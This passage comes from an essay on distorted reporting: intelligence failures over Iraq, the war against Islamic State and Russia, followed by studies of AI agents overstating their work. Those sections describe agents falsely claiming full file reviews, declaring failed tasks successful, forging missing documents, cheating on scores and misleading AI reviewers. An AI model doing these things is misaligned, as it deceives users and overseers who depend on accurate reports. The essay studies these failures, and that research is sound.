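Critics thought this amounted to politicisation. Slate cited another remark in the commission's evidence, from a former Energy Department analyst who said the department's position "made sense politically but not substantively". Two WINPAC analysts pressed the CIA to correct its mistakes after the invasion, and both had to leave the centre. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected to the commission's description of their treatment as bad management.

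Under Rovner's definition, a climate that rewards one answer could be indirect politicisation if it came from policymakers' wishes. The commission thought the climate came mostly from ordinary bureaucracy. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of WINPAC's analysts said that managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 per cent of all CIA analysts. This suggests that WINPAC was not unusually oppressive, although the survey would have missed any analysts who had been pushed out.

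Jervis proposed a better test than asking analysts whether they gave in. In a reply to a critic, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, he argued that if politicisation explained the CIA's judgements, they would have moved towards the administration's view on every important question. But the CIA refused to supply the evidence the administration also wanted of a link between Saddam and terrorists, and its head of analysis reportedly threatened to resign unless the White House stopped pressing her. So analysts could resist when they disagreed. The test is not conclusive, because pressure may work best on questions where the evidence is unclear and the analysts already partly agree.

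Jervis's *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), a review of the American and British inquiries, defended the analysts' inferences as more plausible at the time than the alternatives. The commission agreed that suspecting Iraq was reasonable, but objected to how certain the agencies sounded.

Much of that certainty came from editing. The estimate was 90 pages long, and busy readers relied on the Key Judgments at the front. Officials dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the Key Judgments while trying to make the estimate match an unclassified paper on Iraq that they were also preparing. Headlines in the president's daily briefing were sometimes more alarming than the articles under them. The briefing also ran so many items on Iraq that one informant's claims could look like several confirmations.

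The agencies also agreed less than they appeared to. Without the tubes, the CIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which knew most about centrifuges, rejected the tubes as evidence but thought Iraq's other activities were enough. If the CIA had accepted the department's expertise on the tubes, it would have had to withdraw its own conclusion. Readers of the estimate learned that "most agencies" believed Iraq was rebuilding the programme, but this wording hid the conflict between their reasons.

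The clearest case of a hidden doubt concerned an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball. He supplied almost all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons factories, and he had made it up. One division of the CIA's spying branch spent months pointing out problems with his story. Early in 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was trying to remove weak claims from a speech to the United Nations, but nobody told him about Curveball. Some officials between Powell and that division knew about the problems but not how much of the intelligence depended on Curveball. Others knew how much depended on him but denied knowing about the problems. A few at WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons analysis, knew both and still did not warn Powell.

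Outside the Curveball case, most of the analysts seem to have told leaders what they believed, but in firmer language than their evidence justified. The commission had no authority to investigate how those leaders used the intelligence.

### The war against Islamic State

US Central Command (CENTCOM) runs American military operations in the Middle East. After it began bombing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014, its intelligence staff had to assess how the war was going, and therefore how well their own generals' strategy was working. In May 2015 an analyst formally complained that senior officials were altering assessments to make the campaign look more successful.

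The House Joint Task Force (2016), an investigation by three Republican members of Congress, found that CENTCOM's assessments of four campaigns in Iraq were consistently more positive than those of other intelligence agencies, and usually more positive than events justified. They were also more positive than the judgements of many of CENTCOM's own senior analysts. In an official survey, 40 per cent of analysts reported an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the previous year. In 32 of their 71 written comments, respondents alleged that somebody had distorted intelligence to fit a positive story.

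The task force found that senior officials often cited reports from troops in the field as a reason to change an assessment. Several analysts said these changes made the Iraqi army look better, and nobody the task force interviewed could recall one that made it look worse. The task force also found that officials "softened" assessments by adding uncertainty. If an analyst wrote that an Iraqi division would probably collapse, her editor might change this to "could face difficulties". The edited version is more cautious and contains nothing false, but it makes the division's prospects look better.

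The Pentagon's inspector general reached a more favourable conclusion in January 2017. The Washington Times (2017) reported that his office found no "systematic or intentional distortion" by the leaders of CENTCOM's intelligence staff and did not conclude that anyone had committed misconduct, but was troubled that half the analysts it surveyed believed there had been distortion. General Lloyd Austin, CENTCOM's commander at the time, told investigators he had never asked for rosy assessments. Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general, told Congress that his team had interviewed 120 witnesses. According to Courthouse News, very few alleged falsification, and none identified a specific report with false facts or analysis.

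The inspector general had much better evidence. The task force interviewed about ten people, with Pentagon officials in the room. Four other analysts refused to talk to it, and the Pentagon withheld some of the documents it asked for. But the inspector general was also looking for falsehood and intent, while the task force examined which way the assessments were biased. Officers who sincerely trusted their own troops' reports could have produced consistently biased assessments without falsifying anything. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the task force thought the inspector general's findings echoed many of its own.

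Neither inquiry blamed the White House. The Los Angeles Times' *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State* (2016) noted that the task force's report does not suggest the White House tried to manipulate the intelligence, although some critics had accused it of doing so. War on the Rocks had earlier observed that the pressure seemed to come from CENTCOM's own intelligence chain of command.

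CENTCOM's optimism may still have reached the president. Its intelligence chiefs spoke to the Director of National Intelligence several times a week before he briefed the president, bypassing the usual process in which other agencies comment. The task force could not establish how much these calls changed what the president heard. The public did hear the optimism in the spring of 2015, when officials announced that Islamic State was on the defensive and losing ground. About a week after one such statement, the group captured the city of Ramadi.

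### Russia before the invasion of Ukraine

Nobody outside the Russian government has seen what Vladimir Putin's intelligence services told him before he invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The best account is *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*, an August 2022 *Washington Post* article by Greg Miller and Catherine Belton that drew on intercepted communications and other sensitive material. It focuses on the FSB, Russia's main security service, which had spent decades spying on Ukraine and paying off its officials. The newspaper found that a branch of the FSB had assured Moscow that the Ukrainian government would fall quickly, as it summarised in *5 things you need to know about Russia's intelligence failures*.

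The reporters could not determine whether the FSB believed this. Ukrainian and Western officials thought the agency's analysts either did not realise how hard Ukraine would fight, or knew but could not tell Putin, according to the article as quoted in Hot Air's *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed* (2022).

Some of the officers evidently did believe that Kyiv would fall quickly. In the last days before the invasion, they told informants in Kyiv to leave the city but leave their house keys behind, and they were arranging places for themselves to stay there. However, the officers planning the occupation may have been relying on colleagues who knew that a quick victory was unlikely.

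Former FSB officers describe fabrication at lower levels of the service. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022) reports an investigation by the Russian outlet IStories, in which one former officer recalled reports that Ukraine's regions had no real connection with Kyiv and were keen to join Russia. The department's main informants were Ukrainian officials who had fled to Russia from 2014 onwards, and many of them used the FSB for their own ends. Like Curveball, they could mislead sincere officers. The FSB had also worked for years to build Russian influence in Ukraine, so reporting that few Ukrainians would welcome the Russian army would have meant admitting failure.

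The climate around Putin would have discouraged officials from voicing doubts anyway. Three days before the invasion, he scolded Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, on national television for fumbling a question about recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. *No War for Old Spies*, from the British defence institute RUSI, offers an explanation other than fear, attributing the failures to outdated Soviet attitudes that could not keep up with changes in intelligence work.

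It is unclear whether Putin punished anyone. According to early reports, Sergei Beseda, the head of the FSB's Ukraine department, was under house arrest. American officials, however, had seen no sign that Putin held anyone to account. In response, the journalist Andrei Soldatov, who had reported on the infighting, told RFE/RL he thought the FSB and the Kremlin were promoting that impression because officially everything was going to plan.

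All these sources have reasons to slant the story. Ukrainian and Western officials gain if Putin looks isolated and badly informed, and former FSB officers may want to blame a rival department. It is plausible that subordinates were too afraid to tell Putin the truth, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about Golikov, which includes published Soviet documents.

### Hedging and the fear of blame

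These five cases are famous because something went wrong or somebody complained, so they cannot show how often intelligence services flatter leaders. Researchers need a large set of ordinary forecasts to estimate that. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared strategic forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what later happened. They found that the forecasts were accurate and, if anything, underconfident. An analyst who gives each of 100 events a 70 per cent chance is underconfident if 85 of them happen.

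*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites this study as evidence that analysts are relatively good at strategic forecasting. It also cites experiments in which British analysts showed little confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The commission found plenty of confirmation bias in the analysis of Iraq. One possible reason is that analysts in an experiment don't face an approaching war or a manager with a strong opinion.

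The Canadian result is hard to reconcile with the idea that analysts habitually tell leaders what they want to hear, at least if leaders want clear answers, as Jervis thought. But analysts are only tempted to flatter a leader who has a preference. If ministers had no fixed opinion about most of the events in the Canadian forecasts, we could learn little from them about how analysts behave when a president has based the case for war on a particular answer.

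Underconfidence may also be a way of avoiding blame. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that a foreign government will fall. If she writes that it will fall and is right, she gains one point of reputation. If she is wrong, an inquiry follows and she loses 15. If she writes that it "may" fall, she gains and loses nothing. The plain statement is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6

so she writes "may", and her reader never learns how sure she was. With these stakes she needs to be about 94 per cent sure before she will commit herself.

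Suppose the leader hopes the government will fall, and pleasing him earns her two points. The plain statement is now worth 1.4, and she will make it whenever she is more than about 81 per cent sure. If the leader dreads the fall, and displeasing him loses her two points, she will avoid the word "will" even when she is certain. She hedges bad news for fear of blame and states good news too firmly because she wants to please him. A reader who saw only her bad news would think her timid. Her hedging resembles the softening at CENTCOM, where officials made the picture more cheerful by adding uncertainty.

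Fear of blame can also make analysts exaggerate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, missing a threat looked far worse than raising a false alarm. The commission on Iraq thought that this atmosphere, together with the approaching war, encouraged analysts to assume the worst. An analyst might then overstate the danger even to a president who would rather hear that there was none.

General warnings against overconfidence are risky. Mandel and Tetlock, in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), point out that intelligence agencies train analysts to beware of overconfidence but almost ignore underconfidence. They worry that analysts who have to answer for their mistakes will hedge everything. An analyst who says 70 per cent when she should say 85 would then say 60, and the leader would learn even less from her.

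## How often do AI agents overstate their work?

Researchers can measure how often an AI agent overstates its work by giving it the same task many times and comparing each transcript with the final report. Nobody can rerun the Iraq estimate to see how often the same analysts would have hidden the same doubts. The results for AI agents vary widely with the model, the task and what researchers count as overstatement.

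Most published rates of false claims are shares of failures or of unfinished work, so a user cannot tell from them how likely a given report is to be wrong. Suppose one agent fails 10 tasks out of 100 and claims success on 8 of those, while another fails 50 out of 100 and claims success on 20. The first falsely claims success on 80 per cent of its failures and the second on 40 per cent, but the second agent's user receives more than twice as many false claims. If both agents also report their real successes, about 8 per cent of the first agent's claims of success are false (8 of 98), compared with 29 per cent of the second's (20 of 70).

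### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents admit leaving a feasible job unfinished. They set five reviewing tasks, including vetting 240 mathematical proofs, planning a software team's work from 519 documents, and deciding whether a payments service with 221 files was ready for release. Nothing was broken or missing, and the researchers checked that all the files would fit within the amount of text each of the eight commercial models can take in at once. The instructions put no pressure on the agents and asked them to say what their review had covered.

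Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. That made 1,140 attempts. In 774 of them, or 67.9 per cent, the agent left at least one file unopened. The reports on those 774 incomplete reviews divide as follows:

| What the report said about coverage | Reports | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% |
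| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two groups together make up the 80.4 per cent that Smyth and colleagues call misleading. About 55 per cent of all 1,140 attempts produced misleading reports.

Agents claimed a full review 775 times but opened every file in only 366 attempts, so at least 409 of those claims (about 53%) were false. On these tasks, a user who received such a claim would have been right slightly more often by disbelieving it.

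Some models claimed to have read far more than they had. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In the release task, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files and wrote that it had read them all, "not a sample". Its report missed a defect in one of the 46 files it skipped. But on another attempt at the proofs, the same model said it had read 74 line by line and described 113 unread ones as the main gap in its account.

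A carefully worded report could be true and still omit skipped work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file does not require reading it, and the agent had not opened 85 of the modules.

The models differed in how they misled as well as how often. When Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it admitted the gap 41 per cent of the time and claimed to have read everything the other 59 per cent. Grok 4.6, from xAI, claimed a full review in only 10 per cent of its incomplete attempts, but did not mention the gap in another 66 per cent. Grok had the lowest rate of explicit false claims among the twelve models, but Opus 5 had the lowest combined rate of false claims and omissions. GPT-5.6-luna had the highest combined rate, at 96 per cent.

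These figures depend on a lenient rule, and a stricter one would have counted more overclaims. Smyth and colleagues treated a file as opened if the agent had seen one line unique to it, even in search results, and they credited the agent with anything read by other agents it had called on for help. In 18 per cent of the attempts that passed this test for every file, the agent had covered less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57 per cent of their lines, and the researchers did not count this as an overclaim.

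The rule determines which files an agent opened, but not what its report claims, so Smyth and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge the reports. It received each agent's report and a list of the files the agent had and had not opened, and sorted each incomplete review into one of the three groups. When they had it judge every case eight times, its verdict was the same every time in 91 per cent of cases. Most of its inconsistency was over whether a report had claimed full coverage or had only failed to mention the gap, which does not affect the 80.4 per cent figure.

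But a judge can be consistently wrong, and the researchers did not compare its verdicts with those of human readers. The judge also comes from the same company as three of the models it judged. The researchers published 17 reports alongside records of what each agent had opened. The judge's verdicts on those reports are easy to accept, but the researchers had picked clear cases.

To test whether the gaps mattered, the researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 per cent. The percentages count individual defects, and most tasks contained three or four.

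The agents missed defects because they had not read the relevant lines, not because they made false claims. They reported 83 per cent of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 2 per cent when they had not. The false claims hid the misses from the user. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 77 per cent, partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where the defects were especially hard to find. Differences between tasks may also have affected the 1.8 figure. Admitting a gap is still useful, because a user who knows that 113 proofs are unread can have someone read them.

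Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other kinds of work. They built large collections of files with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably lead agents to mislead. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The test shows that current agents often mislead when a review is long and tedious, but its five tasks were chosen to produce this behaviour, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents mislead across all their work.

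### Failed tasks reported as successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted how often AI agents told customers that something was done when the company's database showed that it was not. The data came from a public set of simulated customer-service conversations in which eight models handled requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

Out of 9,876 conversations, 1,730 ended in failure. In 616 of these, or 36 per cent, the agent's last message claimed success. In another 44 per cent of the failures, the agent admitted that it could not do what the customer wanted or passed the customer to a human, and the rest were unclear. The agent falsely claimed success in about 6 per cent of all conversations.

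GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13 per cent of its failures, the two Anthropic models in 30 to 35 per cent, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 79 per cent. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it tended to use this reasoning to explain why the request should have succeeded instead of checking whether it had. That finding covers only one model. The models also did not all fail the same requests, so some of the difference in their rates may come from the requests.

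Advani sorted the closing messages with a program that looked for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". This method is crude, but people who read 200 of the messages agreed with the program on about 92 per cent.

The rate also depended on the setting. Agents claimed success in nearly half of their failures for the airline and the shop, but in only 3 per cent for the telephone company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Perhaps agents make fewer false claims when the other party can see what happened. But only one setting allowed such checks, it had 15 false claims, and it differed from the other two in other ways.

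Advani looked for the same pattern in a second collection, where agents used simulated apps for email, shopping and music and could then record "success" or "fail". In the 1,879 failed attempts where the agent recorded one or the other, it recorded success 76 per cent of the time. The fixed labels avoid any argument about wording, but they gave agents no way to say they were unsure. The models were also much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out 3,120 attempts in which the agent recorded nothing.

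### When the task is impossible

The failures in those conversations had many causes, and the agents may not have noticed every failure. Guo and colleagues created failures that an agent could hardly miss. They wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, each with an obstacle, and tested 11 models, most from 2025. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent hid the problem.

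| Obstacle | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file lacks the information needed | 76.4% | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi K2) |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is beside it | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| There is no tool for downloading the document | 72.1% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model) |
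| The document to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (a DeepSeek model) |

No model was honest throughout. A single honesty score for Llama 3.1 or GPT-5 would be misleading, because each model's honesty varied with the type of failure. Llama 3.1 almost never passed off the neighbouring file as the right one, but it hid nearly every failed download. GPT-5 always disclosed that a document did not exist, but it hid 72.5 per cent of the failures caused by a missing download tool.

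When the document did not exist, agents also forged one in 45 per cent of tasks on average, saving it under the requested name without disclosing that it was invented. GPT-5 often made up files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so Guo and colleagues counted it as honest.

The high rates are partly due to the instructions. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as A, B, C or D, which left the agent no room to report that a file would not open. When the researchers removed this requirement for three of the models, the rates of hidden failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent, from 95 to 72.5 and from 87.5 to 52.5, so the agents still hid about half of the failures or more.

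GPT-5 judged the answers, including its own. Each model's percentage is based on only about 40 tasks, so small differences between models mean little. Because every task contained an obstacle, the results show what agents do after something goes wrong, not how often that happens.

### Complaints from real users

Another weakness of tests is that a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Tang, Chen and colleagues avoided this in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) by studying 20,574 real sessions in which programmers worked with AI agents, using logs the programmers had made public. The researchers used a model to find each episode in which a programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and then to discard any that the conversation did not support. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

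In 22.58 per cent of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work. Typically it said that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the programmer corrected it. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent also claimed to have followed an explicit instruction when it had not.

The 22.58 per cent figure is a share of episodes, not of sessions. It comes to about 3,640 episodes of false reporting, which would affect under 18 per cent of sessions if no session had more than one. Some sessions probably had several, so the share of sessions with a recorded complaint of this kind is probably lower.

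There may still be more false reports than complaints. Programmers can't object to a false report they don't notice, and some who notice will fix the problem without mentioning it. They will find out that a button doesn't work as soon as they press it, but they may never find out that the agent skipped files it claimed to have checked. The logs are therefore more likely to include the false reports that did the least harm.

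Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became less frequent. Its share can grow even if agents misreport less often, as would happen if coding errors fell by half and false reports fell by a quarter. The increase in share is uncertain because it was not statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at agents built into code editors and agents that work from a command line.

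### Work that is hard to check

In the Redwood Research essay of April 2026, Greenblatt describes using agents on harder and vaguer work, such as small research projects, where people can't judge the results as quickly as programmers can usually tell whether code runs. He writes that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often oversold what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. In his experience, AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it.

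Greenblatt describes an agent that ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, although the script had printed errors. Another agent wrote a set of test questions, some of which gave away part of their own answers, and presented a neatly formatted sample without mentioning this. When Greenblatt asked whether there were any problems, it identified the flaw at once. He also required agents to go through a checklist and state that they had completed the whole task before they could stop, and they sometimes said this when it was false. He almost never saw an agent volunteer that it was unsure whether its work was any good.

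Greenblatt says that if a human colleague behaved like this, he would consider them pathologically dishonest, although he grants that the comparison has limits. He also says he has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie.

This is one expert's experience, and his use of the models is unusual because he often leaves agents to run unsupervised for a long time on tasks near the limit of their abilities. Some people had also told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment of agents used inside four AI companies, also includes cases of agents giving misleading accounts of what they had achieved.

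Greenblatt saw about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the models of 2027 as his were for the models of 2026, so better results on the old tasks would not be enough to confirm them. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on work so hard to judge that human experts often disagree about it.

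The year is not over until April 2027. Smyth and colleagues tested newer models than Greenblatt had used and still found misleading reports in most incomplete reviews, which suggests the problem persisted in September 2026. But their tasks were quite different from his, and they unsurprisingly built tasks that produce the behaviour he described, since they had set out to measure it.

### Dishonesty or incompetence?

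An agent that cannot do a task may also be unable to tell that it has failed. If so, some of these false reports are honest mistakes, and more capable models should make fewer of them.

This explanation is most plausible for the customer-service results. An agent that sends a refund request in the wrong form may assume it succeeded because no error message appeared. Yang and colleagues give a similar example from programming. A user could see only some of a program's security warnings, so the agent raised a limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see them all. But the page was still set to request only 100. The agent had changed one setting and missed another, which is also a common mistake among human programmers. It should have tested the page before promising a result, but its report may have been sincere.

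In that study, 235 of the unfaithful claims, or 69 per cent, overstated success. That percentage is based only on claims already known to be unfaithful, so it does not measure how often agents make such claims.

Incompetence is a weaker explanation when the agent's own record already contains evidence of the failure. In *AgentSWE*, one builder called its web-research agent complete and said all its citations worked, one round after a judge reported that no citations matched. Other builders vouched for code they had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol said its finished program produced the required reports in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. It may have tested an earlier version, made one last edit and assumed the results still held. That would be careless, but it would explain the report without any intent to mislead.

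Failing to notice is an even weaker excuse for the agents that Guo and colleagues tested. One searched for the dose of a drug, logged that it had found none, and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

File reviews are somewhere in between. These agents can easily open files, so they did not leave any unread for lack of skill, but they may find it harder to keep track of what they have opened. An agent that has run dozens of searches might lose count and report 221 files after opening 175, but losing count does not easily explain a report of 240 proofs when there was only one.

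Smyth and colleagues also found a more innocent kind of error when they gave a model a single faulty proof. Sometimes the model described the faulty step in its correct form, as if reading the expected argument instead of the one on the page, and approved the proof. People make the same mistake when they proofread their own writing. But the model also wrote that it had checked the argument line by line, which it had no good reason to claim.

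Smyth and colleagues compared stronger and weaker models within the Claude and GPT families and found that, when a review was incomplete, stronger models were about as likely as weaker ones to present it as complete. If incompetence were the main cause, the stronger models should have been more candid, so this is some evidence against that explanation, although it covers only six models and five tasks.

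A better test would be to check whether agents also make mistakes that understate their work, such as opening every file but reporting that they missed a few. The file-review study could not detect these mistakes because it automatically grouped together all attempts that opened every file, without asking the judge what each report claimed.

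## What happens when AI reports pass through other AIs and the developer?

An AI agent's report may pass through other AIs before it reaches the person who asked for the work. On a large job, the agent may divide the work among subagents, other AI agents that each do one part and report back to it. An AI reviewer may then check the result before any person reads it. If that person works for the model's developer, their experience may also affect what the company tells the public about the model. As in a human hierarchy, a doubt can get lost at any of these steps.

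### Reports from subagents

Smyth and colleagues ran a separate experiment on delegation. Three Claude models and three GPT models each attempted each of the five reviewing tasks 20 times with subagents and 20 times without, for 1,200 further attempts. The instructions told the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents and combine their findings, or to do all the work itself. Everything else was the same, and the agents always complied. As before, the agent got credit for files that its subagents opened.

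| | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 | 183 |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegating to subagents improved the reviews and reduced misleading reports from 46 per cent of all attempts to about 31 per cent. But among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent. Most of the drop in admitted gaps came from the Claude models, which admitted 56 when working alone and 10 when using subagents. The GPT models rarely admitted gaps either way.

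When the agents used subagents, their false claims of a full review fell from 207 to 98, but reports that did not mention that the review was incomplete rose from 69 to 85.

Delegation may have let the agents finish many of the reviews whose gaps they would otherwise have admitted. That would change the mix of reviews left incomplete, even if the agents were no less candid. Or the coordinating agent may not have known about the gaps. An agent that works alone has a record of every file it opened, but a coordinating agent may know what its subagents read only from their reports. If a subagent skips 40 files and reports them as reviewed, the coordinating agent may repeat the claim without any sign that it is false. The experiment checked only the final report against what all the agents had read, so it cannot show whether a false claim began with a subagent or the coordinating agent.

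This risk appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the company's tests of the model and the risks they revealed. Before publishing it, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the chapter on alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 flagged that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it coordinates other agents. Internal reports and preliminary measurements had suggested that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

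Anthropic published Mythos 5's summary of its review, called it broadly reasonable and said it planned to include tests with several agents in future. The summary does not include a figure for how often Opus 5 passes on unchecked claims.

### AI reviewers

Mythos 5 had access to much of Anthropic's internal discussion and was asked directly to look for omissions. AI reviewers often have less information and guidance. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt writes that a separate AI gives a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work if he asks it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On harder work, he found that the review could go wrong in several ways.

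An agent that launches its own reviewer also writes the reviewer's instructions, and Greenblatt found that these instructions sometimes led to a much less critical review. Suppose an agent has built an online shop with a broken payment page. It could ask the reviewer to find anything that would stop a customer from buying, or only to confirm that every page loads. A reviewer given the second instruction could follow it correctly and still approve the shop. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that the agent has a general habit of playing down problems, which carries over into the instructions it writes.

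The agent's write-up can also convince the reviewer that the agent achieved something it did not. Greenblatt occasionally saw this even when the reviewer had explicit instructions to look for the kind of cheating the agent had used. When a reviewer noticed that part of a task was missing, the agent often called it future work or blamed a nonexistent time limit, and AI reviewers often accepted these excuses. Agents responded much more readily when a human user even hinted that something needed doing.

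Reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it. Greenblatt once had several agents work separately on raising the same score, then asked another agent to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had scored high through blatant cheating. The merging agent summarized the approaches in enough detail for a careful reader to work this out, but it did not point out the cheating, and Greenblatt wasted time having it merge and tune them. When he asked about cheating, the agent immediately confirmed it.

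This makes it risky to let a reviewer choose between attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of cheating, and a cheating attempt always looks better than an honest one. With one attempt, the user gets a cheat 10 per cent of the time. If five agents try and the reviewer picks the best-looking result, the chance that it is a cheat is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41

or about 41 per cent. Greenblatt thinks he sees more cheating when he uses methods like this, although he allows that the larger tasks he uses them on may be part of the reason.

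More rounds of review may not solve the problem. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project when the agents had already used AI reviews to decide what to work on. Agents that keep revising until one reviewer stops objecting may produce work that tends to satisfy other reviewers too.

Greenblatt did not count these failures, so his essay doesn't show how common they are. But if AI reviewers share the weaknesses he describes, their reviews are less independent than they seem, because the reviewer may be relying on the same misleading write-up as the user.

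### Developers' accounts of their own models

A developer knows far more about its models than the public does, and it earns money by selling them. Greenblatt writes that a reader of Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would expect very well-behaved models, but that the models often behaved badly in his work. He says others he talked to commonly had the same experience.

He offers three explanations for the gap. His work is unusual, so the cards may be more accurate for typical users. Anthropic may also have relied too heavily on its own tests and its staff's experience, and so improved the models mainly in the situations it measured. Either of these could produce a gap even if everyone at Anthropic wrote exactly what they believed. But he thinks they explain only part of it, and that commercial incentives to understate problems, or other biases, might account for the rest.

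A card can also report a real improvement that users never experience. Suppose an old model makes false claims on 10 per cent of easy tasks and 50 per cent of hard ones, and a new model does so on 5 per cent and 40 per cent. If the developer tests only easy tasks, it can truthfully report that false claims have halved. But users who gave the old model easy tasks may give the new one hard tasks, because it can now attempt them. Those users would then see false claims rise from 10 to 40 per cent. Greenblatt suspects something like this affects Anthropic's comparisons, since misbehaviour tends to appear on tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

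He was therefore sceptical when Anthropic called its next model, Mythos Preview, its best-aligned "on essentially every dimension we can measure". He had not used the model and relied on public documents. He noted that it still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. He also considered the more favourable possibility that Anthropic's models had improved with each release but had started from a low level.

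Much of the evidence in these cards comes from the developer's own models. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests of Opus 5. In the main behavioural audit, versions of two other Claude models put Opus 5 through about 3,200 sessions, and Mythos 5 scored the results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi described that earlier model as "mostly evaluated by Claude". People could not read so many transcripts closely, so some automation is unavoidable. But models from the same company may share blind spots, and a judging model swayed by another model's write-up will score it too highly.

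Developers can also leave out results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5 with Google's brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, but complained that both companies mentioned tests without revealing the results. Readers at least know that those tests took place. If a company never mentions a test, readers cannot treat its silence as bad news.

### Bad news that developers publish

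Developers do publish some findings that reflect badly on their models. Anthropic now scores "false completion claims", which it defines as claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. It reported that Opus 5 misled users about as often as other recent Claude models, or less often, and was much better at admitting bad or lazy work. But a review of the model's behaviour during training found that it had invented program output, file contents and citations for work it had not done, and had given a surprising number of confident answers that it was privately unsure about.

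The audit scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Anthropic warns that they are often hard to interpret in absolute terms, because they depend on which scenarios the testers chose. Opus 5 can therefore do well in the audit even though it misled Smyth and colleagues in most of its incomplete file reviews.

In its card for the newer Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall. Admitting the worse result makes the claimed improvement more believable. Publishing the same score with every model also makes a bad result harder to hide, since readers would notice if the score were missing.

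OpenAI has also published unflattering results. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. At that rate, someone who gave the model 20 tasks every working day could expect about one such incident a month. Less serious overclaims might not be objectionable enough to be included in that figure.

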